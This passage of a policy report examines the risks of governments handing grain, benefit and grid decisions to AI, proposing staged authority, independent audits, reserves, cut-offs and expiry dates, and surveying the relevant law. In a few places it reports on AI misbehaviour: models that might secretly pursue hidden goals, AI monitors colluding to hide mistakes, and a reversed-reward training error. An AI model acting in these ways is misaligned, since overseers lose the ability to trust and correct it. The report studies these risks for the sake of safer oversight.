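There is much more reason to doubt that more capable AI reduces the risk when trust in it leads a government to give up its protection. Suppose officials' forecasts fail badly one year in ten, each time leaving a country 100,000 tonnes short of grain. A reserve of 90,000 tonnes cuts the shortage to 10,000. A better AI forecaster fails one year in a hundred, so the ministry gives up the reserve, and a failure of the same size then leaves the country short of the full 100,000 tonnes.

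| | Officials, with reserve | AI, without reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Bad forecasts | One year in 10 | One year in 100 |
| Shortage when one happens | 10,000 tonnes | 100,000 tonnes |
| Average shortage per year | 1,000 tonnes | 1,000 tonnes |

The averages are equal, but the single large shortage would probably kill more people than ten small ones. In China, deaths rose faster and faster as food ran out.

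If the ministry kept its reserve, the better forecaster would make the country safer. Nobody has measured how often governments give up reserves because they trust AI, but Malawi provides a precedent. The case for cutting its grain reserve to 60,000 tonnes relied partly on having an early warning system.

### Progress is fastest where answers can be checked

Developers improve models partly by rewarding correct answers, which is easiest when a computer can check them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the recent acceleration in AI progress is concentrated in programming and mathematics, and says that progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

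METR's November update included tasks that require more judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, but METR's researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. In their own trial, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote.

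AI can still improve at tasks whose results are slow or difficult to check. METR found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too, and AI forecasters nearly caught up with professionals within about a year, even though forecasting questions can take months to resolve. But those forecasters can practise on many past questions, while a ministry has few past famines to learn from.

This uneven progress could mislead a government. A tax office might find within months that an AI matches payroll records almost perfectly, and ministers could then give the same system authority over grain or pensions, even though its success at matching records is little evidence that it can manage either.

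### Whether institutions would cope

The harm done by the remaining mistakes depends partly on how people respond to them, and writers on AI disagree about that. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies without being autonomous intelligences. In the 2026 sequel, Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects. They also call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

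If governments hand over authority slowly, they will have time to discover mistakes. The UAE's record so far is consistent with a slow handover, since its plan to convert half of government operations to AI in two years has mostly produced office tools and a cautious law. But a government under pressure to meet a deadline could still move faster than its staff can learn.

*AI as Social Technology* (Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, 2026) compares large AI models to markets and bureaucracies, which organise relations among people, and argues against seeing the models as self-motivated agents in the making. Farrell and Shalizi don't expect AI to produce a "truly post-human bureaucracy". On this view, a grain ministry with a more capable model would still have to deal with district chiefs who lie about the harvest. That seems right, but the model's own mistakes could still do harm. If the ministry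 has given an AI system the authority to set quotas, the system can set a bad one without having any motives of its own.

The essay *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* is much less optimistic about institutions. It argues that a moderately capable AI could do enormous harm because people ignore warnings or drop safety measures to save 2 percent of costs, whereas most stories of AI catastrophe pit a brilliant AI against fairly competent people. In one of its examples, a programming error at OpenAI reversed the reward used to train a model. Human raters had given sexually explicit text very low scores, so the training pushed the model to produce as much of it as possible. The team was asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

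Most of the essay's scenarios involve AI systems with bad goals, so it is mainly evidence about incompetent principals. It also discusses a risk raised by the researcher John Wentworth that is closer to honest AI error. Wentworth fears that early advanced AI will produce "slop", plausible but wrong solutions for making later systems safe, and that people will accept them because they are hard to check.

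One commenter replies that widespread incompetence would also limit the damage, because AI development depends on chip factories and laboratories that a large enough disaster would disrupt. This is a reasonable objection to predictions of human extinction, but a weak one to predictions of a famine in one country, which could kill a million people without affecting any chip factories.

In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, thinks that if advanced AI turns out badly, the most likely cause is a "hot mess" of many smaller failures. (Hägele and colleagues use "hot mess" differently, to mean erratic errors in a model.) Barak says that current models show "bounded misalignment", meaning that they may misunderstand an instruction, or follow it too literally or too eagerly, but don't pretend to do one task while secretly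 pursuing an unrelated goal. Barak can't rule out that more capable models will. Still, this account of current models suggests that flawed work on the assigned task is a more immediate problem than hidden goals, contrary to the argument that began this section.

Barak concludes that AI systems can monitor one another because they won't conspire to hide mistakes. But honest monitors can still miss the same mistakes. Kaddour and colleagues' three models, for example, agreed on predictions that were mostly wrong.

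Barak and the low-competence essay therefore disagree about where the difficulty lies. Barak wants better monitoring and oversight, while the essay predicts that people will see the warnings and do nothing. Robodebt supports the essay's prediction, since the Australian government kept the scheme running for almost three years after newspapers reported the fault. Robodebt also supports Kapoor and colleagues' view that institutions are a source of stability, because a court case ended the scheme.

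### The cost of keeping people in charge

The famines in this report were caused by people, who set China's quotas and sold Malawi's reserve, so keeping AI out of government doesn't prevent administrative disasters. If an AI administrator would do better, delaying its use does harm. Kapoor and colleagues make this point about self-driving cars, which people resist even though they are safer than human drivers. Barak fears that governments will restrict AI in healthcare while speeding up its use in weapons.

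Suppose officials cause a food disaster once every 50 years and each one kills 100,000 people, an average of 2,000 deaths a year. An AI administrator that caused equally large disasters once every 100 years would save 1,000 lives a year. But if all its districts made the same mistake and each disaster killed 1 million people, the average would be 10,000 deaths a year. The AI would then have to cause a disaster less than once every 500 years to be safer than the officials, and no government could establish from experience that it met that standard.

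Whether an AI would do better than human administrators also depends on which ones it is compared with. An AI would compare well with Mao's officials, but most governments considering one have a freer press and better statistics than China had in 1959. They could also get some of the benefit by using AI as an adviser and keeping officials in charge.

However, advice is useful only if somebody acts on it. In October 2001, Save the Children correctly warned of famine in Malawi, but the government and donors rejected the warning. An AI with the same evidence and the authority to order imports could have acted that month, but it could have acted just as quickly on FEWSNET's mistaken forecast of a surplus.

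### How experts rank the danger

The table shows how likely each risk was to become catastrophic by 2030, according to experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues. It lists the five risks the experts considered most severe on average, followed by misalignment.

| Risk | If current practices continue | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
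| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |

"Lack of capability or robustness", the category closest to incompetence, was outside the top five. The panel put its chance of becoming catastrophic, even with precautions, at between 5 and 10 percent, so it can't have rated it far below misalignment. This is some evidence against treating incompetence as a minor problem.

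The survey divides incompetent administration among several categories, so its place in the ranking is unclear. "Dangerous capabilities" includes mass harm from an AI system's failure as well as from misuse or misalignment. "Loss of human agency" covers people delegating key decisions to AI, and "competitive dynamics" covers developers rushing out error-prone systems. "Overreliance and unsafe use" ranked 20th by severity but 8th when all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most. One possible reason is that experts rated severity only for risks in their own field.

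The experts answered between September and November 2025, before most of the progress described here. Saeri and colleagues also warn that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do, so the percentages may be too high for both incompetence and misalignment.

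## Limits on authority that keep errors recoverable

A government that can't prove an AI administrator is safe can still limit how much harm one mistake does. Each safeguard below weakens at least one of the five conditions that turn a mistake into a catastrophe. No government has tried them on an AI system that runs a ministry, so the evidence comes from older failures, and some safeguards have only arguments to support them.

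| Safeguard | Condition it weakens | Main cost | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority widened in stages | Multiplication | Savings arrive later | Arithmetic, and a Robodebt pilot that gave a warning |
| Independent measurement of results | Concealment or delay | Inspectors and surveys | Nutrition surveys that changed donors' minds in Malawi |
| Reserve that the AI's forecast can't reduce | No reserve | Storage and spoilage | Estimates of what Malawi's missing maize could have done |
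| Appeal before a decision takes effect | Authority | Slower recovery of real debts | Harm in places that did the opposite |
| Automatic cut-off | Multiplication, delay | False alarms | Calculations for the Ohio blackout |
| Different models | Multiplication | Testing each model | Argument and simulations |
| Staff who can do the work by hand | Delay | Salaries | Mostly argument |
| Expiry date | Authority, delay | Repeated reviews | Argument |

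### Widening authority in stages

Suppose an agency lets an AI system make 10,000 decisions a day. Two percent are wrong, and nobody finds out for 200 days:

10,000 × 0.02 × 200 = 40,000 wrong decisions

Now suppose the agency starts with 100 decisions a day and audits every one for five days. It should expect about 10 of those 500 decisions to be wrong, and it has about a 97 percent chance of finding at least five, so it would almost certainly notice the problem after harming about 10 people. If each check takes ten minutes, the audit would take one official about two weeks.

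The agency should decide in advance how many errors are too many. If it stops the trial at five errors, it will sometimes reject a good system, because one that is wrong only 0.5 percent of the time has about an 11 percent chance of making at least five errors in 500 decisions. A second trial would clear most of the good systems that failed the first, but it would take another two weeks.

A short trial is likely to miss errors that cluster on a few days. If a system gets everything wrong on one day in fifty and makes no errors on the others, its average error rate is 2 percent, but a five-day trial has only about a 10 percent chance of including a bad day.

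Officials can also bury the results, as they did with Robodebt's pilot. The system's authority should therefore not expand until somebody outside the project approves the next stage. That person shouldn't be a minister who is scored on the speed of adoption.

### How much a clean trial can prove

The 300 clean trials needed to rule out a 1 percent failure rate are one case of a general rule. If a system fails at a rate p, its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is

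(1 − p)ⁿ

After n trials without a failure, a tester can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A system that failed at that rate would still have about a 5 percent chance of getting through all n trials without a failure.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be | Time at 100 audited decisions a day | Time at one national plan a year |
|---|---|---|---|
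| 300 | 1 in 100 | 3 days | 300 years |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 30 days | 3,000 years |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 300 days | 30,000 years |

Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials if none fail, and about 47,000 if one does. A new version of the model may fail in new ways, so the count should start again with each update. If the supplier updates the model every three months, the agency would have to audit about 330 decisions a day to complete even 30,000 trials before the next update.

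The trials also have to be independent and resemble future cases. Thirty thousand quotas from one rainy year provide very little evidence about droughts. Simulating 30,000 harvests would be quick, but the results would be only as accurate as the simulator.

A government that delegates a national plan therefore has to assume that the plan will sometimes be badly wrong.

### Checking results independently

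Auditing every decision becomes too expensive once a system makes 10,000 a day, but one official can check a random sample of about 50 a day. If 2 percent of decisions were wrong, the official would find about one error a day, and the problem would be fairly clear after ten days. If the agency then stopped the system, it would have made about 2,000 wrong decisions, compared with 40,000 if it had run for 200 days.

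The auditor needs evidence that the system didn't supply, such as an employer's payroll records. For grain, inspectors could weigh the crop from randomly chosen fields, record prices in village markets and measure children's growth. Measurements of children finally persuaded Malawi's donors.

Independent measurement fails if the inspectors answer to the people they are checking, as China's statisticians did in 1958. It also fails if nobody has to act on the results. A government could reduce both problems by paying inspectors from a separate budget and publishing their findings when the ministry receives them.

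### Reserves that a forecast can't shrink

To keep one bad forecast from removing both the reserve and the warning, a government can base the reserve on past disasters and delivery times:

reserve = worst likely monthly shortage × (months to notice + months to import)

Suppose the worst likely shortage is 30,000 tonnes a month, surveys take a month to reveal it and imports take another two months to arrive. The country then needs 90,000 tonnes in store. If the shortage lasts five months and imports arrive at only half the planned rate in the last two, it needs 120,000. That extra margin is not excessive, since Malawi's imports in 2001 arrived at less than a third of the planned rate.

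The AI system could recommend a larger reserve, but a smaller one should require a decision by people using other evidence.

Storage costs money and grain rots, so officials will always have a respectable reason to sell. A government that paid for the grain outright would be under less pressure to sell than Malawi's agency, which bought its grain with a commercial loan. The government would also need inspectors to confirm that the grain existed and lorries to move it.

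### Appeals before a decision takes effect

An appeal helps most while the person still has the money. The agency should keep paying a benefit, or hold off collecting a debt, until somebody has heard the objection. This delays the recovery of genuine debts, and some people will spend money they owe. The approach also doesn't work for decisions that can't wait, such as how to balance a power grid.

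People who don't answer need protection too, since Robodebt treated their silence as proof that they owed money. Australia has since adopted better rules for its National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for disabled people's support. The Australian Department of Health's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) explains that the agency running the scheme must tell people why it thinks they owe money and give them 28 days to respond. If it then decides to recover the debt, it must explain how and why. People must keep payment records for three years, but can offer other evidence if they haven't kept one in the required format.

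The agency must also try harder to reach people before it suspends their support. It must make at least five attempts, with three to four months between the first and the last, according to the department's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). Attempts don't count while the person is in hospital or homeless. But the agency still seems able to recover a debt from someone who never replies. It would be safer to require the agency to confirm the debt from an independent record before recovering it.

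An appeal achieves little if the reviewer can't change the decision. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) warned of Australian assessments in which even a tribunal could only order a new assessment by the same system. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes a similar problem in aged care, where for almost a year no one could override an algorithm's funding decisions. The government later allowed overrides, but only for results that were "clearly incorrect". Chaney was campaigning for a new law, but complaints about the algorithm had also led the Ombudsman to investigate.

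### Automatic cut-offs

A cut-off stops a system when a measurement passes a limit, without waiting for anyone to understand the fault. A limit of 10,000 orders would have stopped Knight Capital's router after about seven seconds instead of 45 minutes.

Slower systems can have cut-offs too. A grain ministry could suspend purchases in any district where the market price of grain doubled. Maize prices in Malawi had doubled by October 2001, months before donors responded.

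The measurement should come from outside the AI system, because a system that overestimates the harvest will also underestimate the shortage. The ministry has to choose what happens after the stop. Benefits can continue at the last correct rate and grain purchases can pause, but a power grid needs a simpler controller ready to take over at once.

The main drawback is false alarms. If 1,000 districts each have a 1 percent chance a month of passing the limit by accident, the ministry will needlessly suspend purchases in about ten districts every month. Staff will soon want to raise the limit or turn it off. If the ministry also requires a rise in child malnutrition before suspending purchases, and that signal has an independent 1 percent monthly rate of false alarms, there will be about one needless suspension every ten months. But if each signal independently catches 90 percent of real shortages,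 requiring both will catch only 81 percent.

Cut-offs can also spread failures, as the relays did in the 2003 blackout. An agency therefore has to test its cut-offs together, including how several services stopping at once would affect neighbouring ones.

### Other models and trained staff

Using several models limits how far one model's mistake can spread, but a country may need many of them. In the earlier example, a wrong quota leaves a district 50 tonnes short and a correct one leaves 5 tonnes to spare. If two models each cover half of 1,000 districts and one fails, 500 districts are short by a total of 25,000 tonnes, while the other 500 have only 2,500 to spare. Covering the shortage requires at least ten districts with correct quotas for each district with a wrong one. That would take 11 models with independent errors, each covering an equal share of the districts.

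Running two models in every district is more practical. If each is wrong 5 percent of the time and their errors are independent, exactly one will be wrong in about 95 of the 1,000 districts, and officials can investigate those disagreements. Both will be wrong in only two or three. But a ministry can't count on independent errors, especially if both models were trained on the same inflated harvest reports.

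When every model fails, people have to process the cases by hand. At ten minutes a case, 10,000 cases a day would take more than 200 officials. If a tenth of the cases are urgent, 21 officials could handle those and let the rest wait. The backlog would grow by 9,000 cases a day, which is bad but survivable for a week or two.

The officials would need regular practice. An agency could switch off the AI in one region for a day every month and count how many cases the staff handled correctly. The exercises would also reveal missing passwords, forgotten procedures and forms that only the AI system could fill in. Even trained staff can't replace a controller that acts within seconds, and their jobs would be easy to cut from a budget.

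### Expiry dates

An expiry date ends an AI system's authority unless somebody renews it. Without one, a faulty system usually keeps running until somebody decides to stop it. Governments already set expiry dates for rules. Temporary rules under Australia's NDIS changes end after 12 months. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB), lapses after two years unless the office's director decides otherwise.

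*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes something similar for AI systems. A regulator would score each planned use for risk, alignment, effects on outsiders, human control and ease of auditing. It would approve the use only if the lowest score passed a threshold, so a very accurate system that nobody could shut down would fail. In dangerous settings, the bottom of each score's margin of error would have to pass too. That would stop a ministry from treating a few hundred clean trials as proof of near-perfect reliability. Approved uses would receive a certificate with conditions and an expiry date, which the regulator could revoke after an incident.

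Saparning argues for this scheme by analogy with aircraft and medicines but hasn't tested it. Saparning also defines the risk score as the probability and severity of harm, yet requires a high score for approval, so a higher score should presumably mean lower risk.

An expiry date has no force if the agency can't work without the system. Ministers who must either renew a doubtful system or stop all benefit payments will renew it. Expiry dates therefore work only if trained staff or a second system can take over. Timing also matters. Australia has scheduled an independent review of the NDIS changes for 2029, which may improve the law but would be too late to stop a fault that began in 2026.

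### What the law requires

Most current law concerns decisions about individual people, so it gives a benefit claimant more protection than it gives a country whose food supply depends on one forecast.

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules. For uses it classes as high-risk, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its decisions and stop it, and they must be aware of automation bias. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of uses that includes benefit decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The law firm Cooley says the delay happened because the technical standards companies needed to show compliance weren't ready.

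Public authorities have even longer, until 2 August 2030, to bring systems already in use into line under the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. A ministry that installed a system in November 2027 could run it for more than two and a half years without meeting the oversight rules, as long as nobody significantly changed its design.

The list of high-risk uses covers safety components in power and water networks but not harvest forecasts or economic plans. The 2026 amendments also narrowed the definition of a safety function to exclude systems meant only to improve performance or efficiency. An AI system that balanced a power grid should still count as a safety component, because the definition includes any component whose failure would endanger people.

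Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, generally forbids decisions with legal or similarly serious effects if no person is involved. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, so a parliament can still let a ministry automate such decisions.

The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, opposed the change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that a draft by the member states dropped it. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. They still have to negotiate a final text with the European Parliament, so the old rule applies for now.

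Australia still has no general law on automated decisions of the kind the Robodebt commission recommended in 2023. The Attorney-General's Department found 46 provisions in separate laws that authorised automated decisions, and only some of the provisions included safeguards. In 2026 the government assigned the Attorney-General to develop a common framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Chaney's bill would require human oversight and a power to override high-risk decisions, but the government is unlikely to support it.

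Some narrower Australian rules already exist or are about to start. The law firm MinterEllison (2026) explains that agencies and companies covered by the Privacy Act have new duties to be open about automated decisions from 10 December 2026. The NDIS agency must publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they begin, though a week is only enough time to read a description, not to test a system. Plan Partners' *NDIS Bill 2026 passes into law* reports that participants can also have a person review automated decisions, although the health department's summaries of the amendments don't mention this.

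In its guidance on drafting new laws, Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2026) warns that Senate committees will examine whether a law lets a computer make discretionary decisions. That check is sensible, but it wouldn't have caught Robodebt's central mistake, because dividing a year's income evenly across 26 fortnights takes no discretion.

In the United States, a 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI in advance, monitor it in use, and have a plan for discontinuing it if it performs badly. If they can't adequately reduce the risk, they must stop using it. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* adds that agencies may grant waivers but must disclose them publicly.

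Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet the requirements for high-impact AI. When FedScoop asked 28 of them what they had done, some, including NASA and the Labor Department, had met the requirements. Others were still working on them or had reclassified some of their AI uses, and a few seemed to have missed the deadline. Reclassifying can be legitimate, but it can also let an agency avoid the requirements. AI counts as high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for an important decision, and an agency can argue that the principal basis was the judgement of the official who signed it.

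The UAE Government's *Agentic AI for Government Services* (2026) introduces a design guide that limits agents to permitted actions, with people providing support when needed. At a workshop in August, officials also discussed a framework for classifying tasks, according to Aletihad. Neither account lists the tasks agents may perform. The clearest limit is the decree-law's ban on AI exercising discretionary powers.

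That ban may not cover the most dangerous decisions. If the law sets the grain quota at 30 percent of the expected harvest, calculating the quota requires no discretion, so an AI system might be allowed to do it. But the expected harvest is a forecast, and an error of 3 million tonnes in it would make the quota wrong by 900,000 tonnes.
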